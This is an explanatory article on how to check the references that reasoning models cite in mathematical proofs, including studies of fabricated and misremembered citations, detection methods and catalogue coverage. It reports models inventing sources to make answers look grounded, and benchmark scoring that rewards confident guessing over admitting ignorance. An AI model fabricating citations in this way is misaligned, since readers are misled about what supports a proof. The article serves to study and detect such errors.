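# Checking the references that reasoning models cite when the cited results are unknown or do not exist

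## What must be true for a citation to be accurate?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. A reasoning model is a large language model trained to work at length on a problem. Its reasoning trace is the text it writes while it works, before or alongside the final answer. On a hard mathematical problem, the trace contains many appeals to earlier work, which range from "it is known that" to a title with a year and a theorem number. Some of the cited papers do not exist, and others exist but do not contain the cited theorem. In *RESEARCHMATH-14K*, Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) read 100 traces on research-level problems by hand and noticed that models often use citations to make an answer look grounded.

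Invented references turn up in every field. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 non-existent ones appeared in 2025 alone. Mathematics is harder to check than most fields because a proof can fail if a single theorem it borrows does not hold, and because reasoning models now work on problems where even specialists may be unsure which results are established. Volume adds to the difficulty. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 machine-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, a polemic against the release, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object that human attention is too scarce to sort through so much material.

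### Why proofs lean on earlier theorems

*Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (Hales, 2013) describes formal proofs, in which every step follows from the axioms of mathematics by primitive rules of logic. Writing one by hand is impractical for all but trivial theorems, so mathematicians who want one use a proof assistant, a program that builds and checks it. Other mathematicians cite earlier theorems instead of deriving them from the axioms.

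People who cite a theorem often have not worked through its proof. Aberdein (2020), in *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice*, quotes a mathematician who sees "a schism" in the profession between people who refuse to use a result until they have understood its entire proof and people who are content to rely on others. The second group has a practical case, because applying a theorem often takes quite different knowledge from following its proof, as *Conduct and Correctness in Mathematical Publishing* (2012) points out.

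A proof that uses a cited result depends on that result. Suppose an author proves A, cites a theorem that A implies B, and concludes B. If the cited theorem is false, or if nobody has proved it, the author has not established B, however careful the work on A. A cited claim is load-bearing if the proof fails without it, which excludes references that only sketch the history of a problem. The error does not show in the proof itself, since every step after the bad one may be valid. In their paper on *QED*, a system of AI agents that write and check proofs, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) warn that a proof resting on an invented lemma, or auxiliary theorem, can look logically sound.

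Human mathematicians have also been misled by false theorems in real papers. Hales recounts that Waraskiewicz published a theorem in 1937 about which shapes in the plane look alike at every point. Choquet generalized it in 1944, and Bing found a counterexample in 1948. For eleven years, anyone could have cited the false theorem in good faith with every detail of the reference correct.

### The questions, in order

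A claimed prior result is a statement that a model presents as already established, with or without a source. If the model gives a source, a checker has five questions to answer, then a sixth about sources that are absent.

| Question | What the checker needs | Name of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the cited work exist? | A catalogue | Fabricated source |
| 2. Are its title, authors, date and place right? | A catalogue | Misremembered source |
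| 3. Does it contain the stated result? | The full text | Unsupported citation |
| 4. Is the result true? | A mathematician, or a formal proof | False result |
| 5. Do its hypotheses hold where the proof uses it? | The full text and a mathematician | Misapplied theorem |
| Separately: is a work missing that the proof should cite? | All three | Missing attribution |

The questions are ordered mostly by how long they take to answer. A catalogue search takes seconds, while a verdict on a recent theorem can take an expert weeks. But a checker can work on questions 4 and 5 without answering the others first, because checking whether a statement is true doesn't require a source.

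Researchers who count bad references disagree on where to draw the line between question 1 and question 2, and the word "hallucinated" is used for both. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for reference-checking software, applies the word when no authoritative record matches all the essential fields of a citation (title, authors, link or identifier, venue, year). Taken literally, this definition puts a real paper cited with a wrong co-author in the same class as a paper nobody wrote. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) also includes wrong page numbers on a real work, though it keeps a separate class, "potential", for citations that an automatic search cannot settle. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of the computing education literature, has the strictest definition. It requires that the reference contain verifiably fabricated details and that repeated searches by hand have found no matching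 publication. The difference matters a lot to someone reading a proof, who can usually still find the theorem if the author list is garbled, but not if the source is fabricated, meaning that it corresponds to no real work.

Answering question 3 requires the text of the cited work. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the sentence that carries the reference with the passage in the cited work that ought to justify it. If the passage does not support the sentence, the citation is incorrect, even though the work is real. Human authors often fail this test. Jergas's 2015 review of quotation errors in medicine, which Liu and colleagues cite, estimated a total error rate of 25.4%. According to *Connected Theorems* (2025), mathematicians may cite a whole paper without naming the result they rely on, so the checker must first guess which theorem they meant.

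Then comes truth, and here a real source is no guarantee. Brent (2021), in *Some instructive mathematical errors*, tells of a preprint in which Léo Agélas claimed to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about where a certain family of functions takes the value zero. At the heart of the argument was a lemma that extended a theorem Vassilev-Missana had published in a refereed journal in 2016. The theorem concerns two sums. The zeta function ζ(s) adds up 1/nˢ over all positive whole numbers n, and P(s) adds up 1/pˢ over the prime numbers only. For every whole number s above 1, the theorem states,

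(1 − P(s))² = 2/ζ(s) − 1 + P(2s).

Brent rearranged this to

2/ζ(s) = 2 − 2P(s) + P(s)² − P(2s)

and put in s = 2. The left side came to 1.2158542 and the right side to 1.2230397. So the theorem is false, the lemma is false with it, and the proof of the big result collapses. Brent also gives a refutation by hand: write each side as a sum of terms aₙ/nˢ, and at n = 30 the coefficient is −2 on the left and 0 on the right, because the right side has no terms for numbers with three different prime factors.

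In November 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the release also covers the generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, the family Agélas had written about. The result Agélas set out to prove is therefore true, but the argument in the preprint still does not prove it.

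A formal proof can replace much of the mathematician's work on question 4, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the published one. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) raises this concern about formal certificates in general. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities that maintain the proof assistant Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, applies four criteria to Alpöge's proof. Two of them address this concern by checking the statement rather than the reasoning: the library's wording of the hypothesis must be correct, and the code must prove exactly that wording.

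Question 5 is for detecting true theorems cited where they don't apply. For example, a theorem about prime numbers gives no information about 12, and a theorem about continuous functions may fail for a function with a jump. Brent lists this as a separate class of error. One example is a 1960 paper in which Paul Erdős used a known result outside the range where it applies. Karl Norton noticed the error. The theorem Erdős was proving was still true, and he and András Sárközy published a corrected proof in 1980.

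An and colleagues built a similar sequence into QED. For each citation, the program checks that the link works, that the title and authors match, that the statement is at the stated place, that the wording is the same, and that the proof meets all the result's conditions when applying it. None of these checks addresses question 4. The program assumes, as most mathematicians do, that a published theorem is true, so a correct citation of Vassilev-Missana's theorem would pass.

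Erdős's 1960 paper also illustrates the sixth question. In the early 1980s Brent and H. T. Kung needed to know how many different numbers appear in an N-by-N multiplication table. They conjectured a formula for large N, and a slightly adjusted version of it matched the counts to within one percent up to N = 2¹⁷, about 131,000. Erdős then wrote to Brent that the conjecture was false because it contradicted the 1960 theorem, which had appeared in Russian in a journal few people could get hold of. Failing to cite the work an argument draws on can deny someone credit, but here the omission also affected the mathematics, because the uncited paper showed that the conjecture was false. Checking the reference list can't reveal this kind of fault, even if every listed reference is perfect, because the evidence is in a work that the list omits.

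### Three meanings of "unknown"

People call a cited result unknown in three quite different situations.

A cited result may exist but be unknown to the checker. Erdős's theorem had been in print for two decades before Brent and Kung heard of it. Brent learned of the 1980 correction only forty years after it came out, by following a chain of references through a database. A better search or a better-informed colleague can find such a result.

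A result may also be known to some people but absent from the searchable literature. The classic case is a folklore result, which specialists accept as known but which has no standard published source. Aberdein reports two worries about such results. The philosopher Don Fallis fears that everyone may be convinced a folklore theorem is provable while no one has worked through the details. Colin Rittberg and colleagues point out that a referee may reject a young researcher's written proof as unoriginal without being able to cite an earlier one. Other results are found only in unpublished notes, and when An and colleagues switched off QED's citation checks, one attempted proof relied on such a theorem for a key step, which readers could not verify. In late November 2026 there was still no paper proving the Riemann hypothesis, Maier noted, only a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean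 code. A model that cited a journal article for the proof would therefore have cited a fabricated source for an established theorem.

Finally, the cited result may never have been established. In an 1885 letter to Charles Hermite, Thomas Stieltjes claimed to have proved a result about the Möbius function, which assigns −1, 0 or 1 to each whole number according to its prime factors. The result was that the running total of these values up to x never grows faster than a constant times √x. Stieltjes never published a proof, and nobody found one among the papers left at his death. Brent writes that most experts believe the claim is false. A citation of the letter could still pass the first three questions, because the letter is real, can be cited with the right date, and contains the claim, but the citation would not supply a proved theorem.

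The three situations can look identical to someone typing a title into a search engine. A work is an unlocatable source if a given search did not find it, whether or not it exists, so the term can apply in any of the three.

### An invented example

This example and its source are fictional. A reasoning model has to show that if 7 divides n² for a whole number n, then 7 divides n. In its trace, it cites Theorem 3.1 of K. Ostrander and L. Vey, "Prime Divisors of Products", *Annals of Elementary Divisibility* 12 (1974): if a prime p divides a product ab, then p divides a or p divides b. It sets p = 7 and a = b = n, which completes the proof.

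The cited article does not exist, and its authors and journal are also made up. A real checker could not be sure of this and would know only that a search had found nothing. Because there is no article, there is no record to compare the citation's details with and no text in which to look for the result. If the model had instead cited Euclid's *Elements*, which proves this theorem in Book VII, but written Book VIII, the source would be misremembered and a reader could correct it in a minute.

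The cited result, that a prime p which divides ab must divide a or b, is true, and the reader can check it without looking up a source. Suppose p does not divide a. Since p is prime, p and a have no common factor above 1, so there are whole numbers x and y, possibly negative, with px + ay = 1. Multiplying by b gives pbx + aby = b. Both terms on the left are divisible by p, the second because p divides ab, so p divides b.

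The hypotheses hold because 7 is prime. They would fail for 12, which divides 6² = 36 but not 6, so the same argument would lead to a false conclusion even if it cited Euclid correctly. The trace does not attribute the result to Euclid, but few mathematicians would want a citation for a fact from a first course in number theory.

The theorem here is true although its source is fabricated, whereas in Vassilev-Missana's case the source is real and the theorem is false. In neither case is the source's existence or non-existence evidence of whether the theorem is true. The fabricated reference is easy to replace with the short argument above because the theorem is elementary. When a model cites an invented paper for a research-level theorem that its argument depends on, there may be no short argument to substitute, which leaves the reader with neither a source nor a proof.

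## How does a fabricated source differ from a misremembered one?

A misremembered source is an identifiable real work that the citation describes incorrectly, while a fabricated source matches no such work. To tell which one a proof contains, a checker looks at whether the details in the citation (title, authors, journal, year, link) lead to one particular work. If each detail leads to a different work, the source counts as fabricated.

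A fabricated source differs from a misremembered one in whether a reader can trace it to a real paper, regardless of what the writer had in mind. A human author who garbles a reference can usually explain which paper they meant, but a model asked the same question may invent another one.

### Where the line falls

Many of the documented examples come from NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, studied 100 citations that GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text, had flagged as hallucinated. The citations came from 53 papers accepted for the 2025 meeting. According to Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, the software searches the web and academic databases for each citation's authors, title, venue and link, and flags the citation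 if it finds only a partial match or none. A member of GPTZero's staff then checked every flagged citation by hand. Because a partial match is enough for a flag, the 100 citations can include misremembered sources as well as fabricated ones.

The last column of this table applies the definition above to five of them.

| Citation in a NeurIPS paper | What a search found | Class |
|---|---|---|
| "MuSR", four authors, EMNLP 2023 | A real paper from a different conference, ICLR 2024, with two authors missing and one added | Misremembered |
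| An article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe" in an IEEE journal | No such article, and an invented link | Fabricated |
| A paper on few-shot learning, with a preprint number | The number belongs to a paper with another title and other authors | Fabricated |
| Nanda, "Progress in mechanistic interpretability", 2023 | No such title, though a researcher named Neel Nanda wrote several related pieces that year | Fabricated |
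| Paolone and eight others, "A benchmark model for power system stability controls", 2020 | The same nine people wrote a 2020 paper with another title and publisher | Borderline |

A citation with the right title but the wrong journal or conference is misremembered rather than fabricated, because a reader can still find the source. Searching for the MuSR paper's title, for example, will turn it up even if the citation names the wrong conference. A citation that gives real authors but an invented title is usually fabricated, and the remaining details may not identify any particular work. Nanda's name and the year, for example, fit several pieces of writing.

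The Paolone entry is harder to classify because its nine names and year identify one paper. Ansari files it under partial corruption of a real reference, but later describes it as crediting the nine with a paper they never wrote. Both descriptions are fair, and the practical way to decide between them is to open the 2020 paper. If it contains what the citing author relied on, the citation is badly misremembered. If it has nothing to do with benchmark models for stability controls, the cited title refers to a work that nobody wrote.

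Blended titles combine parts of several real ones. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, found many of them in lists of computer science references that they had asked models to write. One was "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing". One real title begins with the same words but ends in "for Grid Computing", and another is "Access Control in Cloud Computing". Although every word of the blended title comes from a real one, the source is fabricated because a reader can't tell which of the two works to open.

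Agrawal and colleagues also told their human labellers to accept a near miss if the title was "close enough to be naturally attributed to human error". In their worked examples, a title missing the word "an" from its subtitle passes, but one missing the whole subtitle fails. Rejecting a title for a missing subtitle is stricter than the definition used here, since such a title often still leads to a single paper.

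Ansari classified 66 of the 100 NeurIPS citations as total fabrications and 27 as partly corrupted real references. Four more had a working identifier that led to an unrelated paper, two were unfilled templates (one lists its author as "Firstname Lastname"), and one was the Nanda title. These numbers are rough because one person did all the coding, and some examples of total fabrications name real journals and conferences, even though the category is supposed to exclude any overlap with real work. Ansari also reports that every citation combined more than one type of fault, but the procedure made this almost inevitable by assigning two codes to every citation.

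Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, examined 69,557 citations by ten models and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that models mostly distort real references and seldom invent whole ones. The result depends on a score from 0 to 100. A citation gets up to 60 points for the words its title shares with the closest database record, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. Naser counts 80 or more as real and anything lower as hallucinated. Of the citations below 80, 58.3% scored at least 65. Only 6.0% scored below 30, which means they resembled no indexed publication.

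A reference with a real title but the wrong journal can get 100 on this score, because the journal earns no points. A reference with a real title but the wrong authors and year scores 60 and counts as hallucinated, although any reader could find the paper. The blended title above shares seven of eleven distinct words with the grid computing title, which is worth 38 points. If a model also attached that paper's authors and year, the invented reference would score 78, in the band that Naser labels "probable real".

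Most citations in that band seem to be real. When Naser had another model search the web for 75 of them, it confirmed 71. Counting the whole band as real would lower GPT-4o-mini's hallucination rate from 45.3% to 16.7%. So a large part of what Naser calls hallucination consists of misremembered sources or correct citations that leave out a long subtitle.

The two studies also differ in that Naser examined everything the models produced on request, while the NeurIPS set includes only citations that authors and reviewers missed and GPTZero later caught. In a statement to Goldman, the NeurIPS board suggested that some authors may have given a model a partial description of a work and asked it to format the reference. An author who did that had a real paper in mind, even if the printed entry doesn't lead to it.

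### Why models invent references

One explanation starts with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to match the statistics of a huge body of text. The resulting model is called a base model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a good base model must produce some falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text is true.

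The argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from a rule. Suppose 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind would then be new. A model that matches the statistics of the text must therefore make roughly 20% of its birthday statements about people whose birthdays it has no data on. Only one of 365 possible dates is right for each person, so nearly all of those statements are false.

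The exact bound, which holds with probability at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, N is the number of examples, and E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The last term, δ, is the model's miscalibration, the gap between the probabilities it assigns and the real frequencies. With s at 20%, E at 364 and a billion examples, the two middle terms each subtract about half a percentage point. A perfectly calibrated model would then get at least about 19% of birthdays wrong.

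Whether this applies to references is less clear. Kalai and Vempala, two of the same researchers, published an earlier version of the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), where they said that it probably does not. They point out that publications get advertised, so even a paper nobody cites tends to appear on its authors' CVs, on institutional pages and in several indexes. Few titles therefore occur only once in the training text, and the bound gives no statistical reason for a model to invent them. They suggest limited capacity as another possible cause of invented titles, since a model has to store a great deal besides article titles.

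*Innovation* (2026), which restates the 2023 result, notes that one form of the bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough, and that removing this dependence on size requires an extra assumption about how probable the unseen facts are.

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. They add that models seldom make this mistake about Einstein's dissertation, which many texts mention. In mathematics, a proof often cites a specific result within a paper. The paper's title may appear in a hundred bibliographies, while the wording of its Lemma 4.7 appears only in the paper. If Kalai and colleagues are right, a base model should do worse on the lemma than on the title.

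The bound also applies only to base models. A program that looks up a fixed list of questions and otherwise answers "I don't know" never hallucinates, although it is badly calibrated. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) gives the floor as the share of facts seen once, minus miscalibration. Developers can therefore train a model to go below the floor, and later training stages do reduce hallucination.

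Later training doesn't remove fabrication, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way tests are scored. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, then a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold in the question and deducting points for errors. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points, so guessing would raise the average score only for a model that is right more than nine times in ten. None of the ten benchmarks tests references, so extending this explanation to citations is an inference. It is plausible because a grader who looks only at the final answer to a mathematical problem has no reason to deduct points for a paper invented on the way there.

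Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) looks for a cause inside one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic, which develops Claude, identified internal components called features, traced how they influence an answer, and switched some on or off. The model refuses by default because one set of features, active for any question, pushes it to reply that it lacks the information. Other features, which respond to familiar names, suppress that set.

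The model answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, which activates the familiar-name features, but declines one about an unknown "Michael Batkin", which does not. When the researchers activated the features artificially during the Batkin question, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

The same thing can happen without any tampering if a model recognizes a name but has little other information about the person. The researchers asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous AI paper that he did not write. It declined to name a paper when asked about a less famous researcher. It also declined for Karpathy when the researchers suppressed the familiar-name features strongly enough.

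The source in the Karpathy answer is misremembered, since its title identifies one real paper. But the same mechanism could just as easily produce a fabricated source by pairing a famous name with an invented title that suits it. That would fit Naser's account of an early ChatGPT test by Walters and Wilder, in which fabricated citations often paired real authors with fictitious titles. The evidence from inside the model is thin, though, because Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and a proof in algebraic topology is longer than those.

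Some fabricated citations have appeared in earlier papers. One of the NeurIPS citations, to a supposed computer vision paper called "Neuralrgb-d", was in the first version of an unrelated preprint, whose authors later removed it. Ansari suspects that a model copied it from there, although nobody has shown that the preprint was in the training data. The source is still fabricated, but it is harder to catch because a web search for the exact title can find it in another paper's reference list.

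These causes can occur together. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) warns against treating invented citations as a single kind of failure, since one model may fail in different ways depending on what its training text contained.

### Asking the model again

If a model makes up a reference, it may make up a different one the next time it is asked. Agrawal and colleagues used this idea to build an early test that needs no catalogue. They had each of six models list five titles on each of 200 computer science topics, and labelled a title as hallucinated if a web search for the exact phrase returned nothing. GPT-4, the best of the six, invented 46.8% of its titles.

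They then asked each model directly, ten times, whether each paper on its own list exists, and took the share of yes answers as the score. They also tested the model indirectly by asking who wrote the paper in three separate sessions and scoring how far the lists of names agreed. The indirect test was inspired by police interviews, where detectives question witnesses separately and compare the details. For "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", the model named Braverman, Garg, Pankratov and Weinstein in one session and Gelles, Moitra and Sahai in another. The lists have no name in common, which suggests that the model had no stored record of the paper.

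Accuracy here is measured by the AUC, the probability that the test scores a randomly chosen real title above a randomly chosen invented one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect test gets 1. On GPT-4's titles, the best direct question reached 0.887 and the indirect question 0.878, and combining the two did better than either. Neither method worked well on the smallest models.

Naser tested a simpler version in 2026 by giving the same model each prompt three times. Of the citations that appeared in only one run, 28.6% matched a database record, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared in at least two. Agreement between different models predicted a match even better. The match rate was 16.5% for titles that only one model produced and 95.6% for titles that three or more produced.

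These filters are easy to run, but they would suit research mathematics poorly. They discard real references along with invented ones, since more than a quarter of the one-off citations were real. The works that models recalled correctly were also widely cited, with a median of 359 to about 1,130 citations depending on the model, compared with a typical 50 to 100 in the fields tested. A specialist paper that supplies one lemma is the kind of source a model might produce only once. Naser also left out reasoning models, and mathematics was not among the four fields, so the 88.9% figure can't be assumed to apply to reasoning traces.

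These tests measure disagreement between a model's answers, so they miss an error that the model repeats consistently. Agrawal and colleagues found an example in 2023. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and, when asked three times who wrote it, answered Hillier and Lieberman every time. Hillier and Lieberman wrote a real book, *Introduction to Operations Research*, and the invented title was similar enough to bring up their names. The test therefore gave a fabricated source the score of a real one. It can also fail the other way, when a model recognizes a real title but can't name the authors.

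Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well such errors can be detected. They put trivia and science questions to several models, drew fifteen extra answers to each question that a model got wrong, and called an error self-consistent if all the answers meant the same thing. A standard detection method, which scores how much a model's answers vary, had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that changed from sample to sample. On self-consistent errors, its AUC was between 0.36 and 0.54, which is about chance or worse. Larger models made fewer errors that changed between samples, but their self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. If references behave like trivia, repeated sampling will catch a smaller share of the mistakes as models grow.

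Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, put the general point in a few words: detection techniques "detect consistency, not correctness".

Asking a second model helps with some of this. Tan and colleagues found that when one model made a self-consistent error on a question, a second model from another company repeated it only 9.6% of the time. A detector they trained on the internal states of both models also did better on self-consistent errors than one trained on the first model alone. But the second model has to be reasonably independent. In Naser's study, two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, overlapped far more in the titles they cited than most pairs did. Even unrelated models could agree on a paper that doesn't exist if both had trained on the preprint with the "Neuralrgb-d" entry.

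### A match on a surname

A checker with access to a catalogue does not have to rely on the model's own assessment of a citation, but its rule for matching citations to records can also be weak. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) presents such a checker, built for eight proofs generated by Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The proofs answer three questions from First Proof, a set of ten problems that mathematicians took from their own unpublished research.

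The program uses a language model to extract every citation from the proof, then searches a preprint server for each one and looks at the top three results. It marks the citation as verified if any cited author's surname appears in one of those results, or if at least half of the title words match. Otherwise it marks the citation as needing a check on the web.

The program extracted 22 citations, matched 16 and left 6 inconclusive. Five of the six came from the proofs on one algebraic topology question, which contained 12 of the 22 extracted citations. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee stress that an inconclusive result does not mean a citation is fabricated, and they confirmed no fabricated citations in any of the eight proofs.

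The 16 matches are weaker evidence than the word "verified" suggests. Two of the proofs cite real work by Jacquet, Piatetski-Shapiro and Shalika, but the program accepted these citations because it found an unrelated preprint and, in one case, a paper on gravitational waves by someone who shares a surname with one of the three. It would have accepted an invented title by the same people on the same evidence.

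The rule accepts a citation based on details that fabricated citations tend to get right. A citation that pairs real authors with an invented title passes if the search results include any work by someone with a matching surname. A citation with a blended title can pass because words in the title match. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee made the rule lenient on purpose, to flag suspicious entries for a person to read, and they say that its output is not a verdict. A stricter rule would require the title, authors and year to all match the same record.

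The rule can accept an entry without settling whether its source is misremembered or fabricated. One accepted entry lists "Hill, Hopkins, J. H. Ravenel", the title "The slice filtration and RO(G)-graded stable stems", the *Annals of Mathematics* and the year 2017. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee call this a real paper with the wrong initials, since Ravenel's are D. C. That would make it a trivial case of misremembering. But they give no record of the paper, and later in the same article they write that they can't tell whether the initials are a slip, belong to somebody else, or are part of an invented attribution. The match doesn't help decide, because a preprint by anyone named Hill could have produced it.

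The entry may instead combine two papers that the three topologists did publish. "On the nonexistence of elements of Kervaire invariant one" appeared in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2016, and "The slice spectral sequence for the C₄ analog of real K-theory" appeared in *Forum Mathematicum* in 2017. The entry has the journal of the first, and the year and part of the subject of the second.

Checking the contents pages of the *Annals* for 2017 would show whether the source is misremembered or fabricated. If the cited title is there, the source is misremembered and can be corrected in a few seconds. If it isn't, the source is fabricated in the same way as the blended title on access control, because its details lead to two different works and neither has the cited title. Until someone checks, the entry can't be classified, though fabrication is more likely because the entry combines details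 of two real papers.

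## What does it show when a cited source cannot be found?

A failed search is evidence that a cited work is fabricated, but it isn't proof, because searches miss real works too. The strength of the evidence depends on where the checker looked. A journal's contents pages can settle whether an article appeared there. There is no complete list of mathematical writing, so a search engine's failure to find a title is weaker evidence.

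### From a failed search to a probability

The calculation uses p, the share of citations of the same kind whose sources are fabricated, and r, the chance that the search finds a work that exists. It assumes that a search never finds a fabricated work.

Suppose a checker looks up 1,000 citations, with p = 0.20 and r = 0.95. The search finds none of the 200 fabricated works. It finds 760 of the 800 real ones and misses the other 40. That leaves 240 unlocatable sources, of which 200, or 83%, are fabricated. In general, fabricated works make up a share p of all citations, and real works that the search misses make up a share (1 − p)(1 − r). The probability that an unlocatable source is fabricated is therefore

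p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − r)).

| Fabricated share p | r = 0 | r = 0.80 | r = 0.95 | r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 56% | 83% | 96% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 21% | 51% | 84% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 9% | 33% |

The top row is realistic for text taken straight from a model. In an experiment on mental health research, *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote literature reviews with 176 citations, 35 of which (19.9%) were fabricated. Son and colleagues put the share at 17.6% for mathematical reasoning traces. The bottom row is closer to papers that people posted under their own names. Yin estimated that in August 2025, 0.39% of the references in new preprints on arXiv, the main preprint server for mathematics, were hallucinated. So when r is 0.95, a title the checker can't find is probably fabricated if it comes from a reasoning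 trace, but probably real if it comes from a preprint.

The share also varies with the topic. GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its citations on major depression but 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, a less familiar subject. If models also invent more references in obscure parts of mathematics, p is higher there. But r is probably lower there, because obscure works are harder to find. These two changes move the probability in opposite directions.

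Searching a second catalogue helps only if it holds works that the first one lacks. Suppose p is 0.005 and each of two searches misses 5% of real works. If the misses are independent, both searches fail on only 0.25% of real works, and the probability of fabrication rises from 9% after one failure to 67% after two. If both searches miss the same works, the probability stays at 9%. Catalogues of mathematics tend to have the same gaps because their editors have similar rules about what to include.

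### What the catalogues hold

Beckenbach, Hulek and Teschke (2024) report in *The extension of zbMATH Open by arXiv preprints* that more than a third of recent mathematical publications are on arXiv. The share exceeds half in several core areas and is about 80% in algebraic geometry. Coverage is thinner for older work. According to *Developing a 21st Century Global Library for Mathematics Research* (2014), arXiv gained 24,176 mathematics papers in 2012, when the catalogue MathSciNet listed 92,191 journal articles. A failed arXiv search for a paper from 1974 is almost no evidence that the paper does not exist, because arXiv opened in 1991. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's program searched only a preprint server, which is a good reason to treat its six inconclusive citations as unresolved.

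Crossref is a registry where publishers record DOIs, the permanent identifiers of articles and books. Crossref's *Stats Page* (2026) lists 182,452,544 records as of April 24, 2026, about 123 million of them for journal articles. The registry covers every field, but it does not include works that never received a DOI through Crossref, even if specialists know them well.

Two catalogues, zbMATH Open and its American counterpart MathSciNet, specialize in mathematics. zbMATH Open is free and grows by around 120,000 records a year. It held about 4.9 million publications from 1755 to 2024 when Deb, Beckenbach and colleagues described it in *An Overview of zbMATH Open Digital Library* (2024). It has absorbed a German review journal that goes back to 1868. In *Give it a try now* (2021), RNBM, a network of French mathematics libraries, rated zbMATH Open's coverage of the years before 1939 as better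 than MathSciNet's.

MathSciNet, which requires a subscription, includes some theses, but its editors do not consider unpublished work and ordinarily leave out unrefereed articles, according to the American Mathematical Society's *Mathematical Reviews Editorial Statement*. Its executive editor, Dunne, warns in *Everything in Its Right Place* that searches are "unforgiving with regard to misspellings", so a search for a misremembered source can fail even though the source exists.

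zbMATH Open had a similar rule about published and refereed work until it added slightly more than 200,000 unpublished arXiv preprints. Its editors chose these from subject categories whose papers usually end up in journals that the catalogue covers. Lecture notes on a professor's website are unlikely to be in either catalogue, and a general web search is the best way to look for them. Google Scholar, which collects its records automatically, also reaches well beyond the curated catalogues, though RNBM notes that it has trouble telling some documents apart and merging duplicates of others.

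For some kinds of real work, r is low in all of these places. Works with titles in other languages are often hard to find because a citation may translate or transliterate the title differently from the catalogue. A search could easily miss Erdős's 1960 paper, which was in Russian, for this reason. Theses and lecture notes may exist only in a university library or on a web page that has disappeared.

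For a private letter, an unpublished manuscript or a paper "in preparation", r can be close to zero. The formula then gives approximately p, so the checker learns almost nothing from the failed search. Mathematicians cite such works in good faith, and a model trained on their papers can easily copy the habit. The only useful checks are to ask the named author or to prove the result without the source.

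### Missing a work that the catalogue holds

A search can also fail when the work is in the catalogue, because authors often change a title or abstract before publication, and sometimes the list of authors changes too. Beckenbach and colleagues had to deal with this when they added the preprints and needed to know which ones zbMATH Open already listed as published articles.

Their program first looks for a shared DOI. If there is none, it retrieves candidate articles and compares the titles, authors and abstracts, because all three are unlikely to change much at once. In a test on pairs already linked by a DOI, the comparison step found 96.89% of the right articles, and 99.51% of its matches were correct.

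When the team ran the program on the real catalogue, the comparison step made 176,858 matches, but only 144,825 had the same title and authors in both places. A simpler search that required an exact match would have missed the other 18%. With p at 0.20, a source that cannot be found is 89% likely to be fabricated if r = 0.97, but 58% likely if r = 0.82.

Both values of r apply only to works that the catalogue holds. The full r is the chance of matching such a work multiplied by the share of real cited works that the catalogue holds. If that share were 90%, an illustrative figure, the better program's r would fall to 0.87 and the probability of fabrication to 66%.

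zbMATH Open has another program that links reference lists to its records, and its designers would rather miss a link than make a wrong one. It splits each reference into title, journal, author and year, retrieves candidates, scores their similarity and accepts a match above a threshold. Deb and colleagues grade it with a measure called informedness:

1 − FN/RP − α × FM/RP − β × FP/RN.

RP is the number of references that have a record in the catalogue, and RN is the number that have none. FN counts references whose record the program missed, FM counts those it linked to the wrong record, and FP counts those it linked although no record exists. The weights α and β penalize wrong links more than missed ones, and the team tried values up to 5. They explain that users notice a wrong link more than a missing one.

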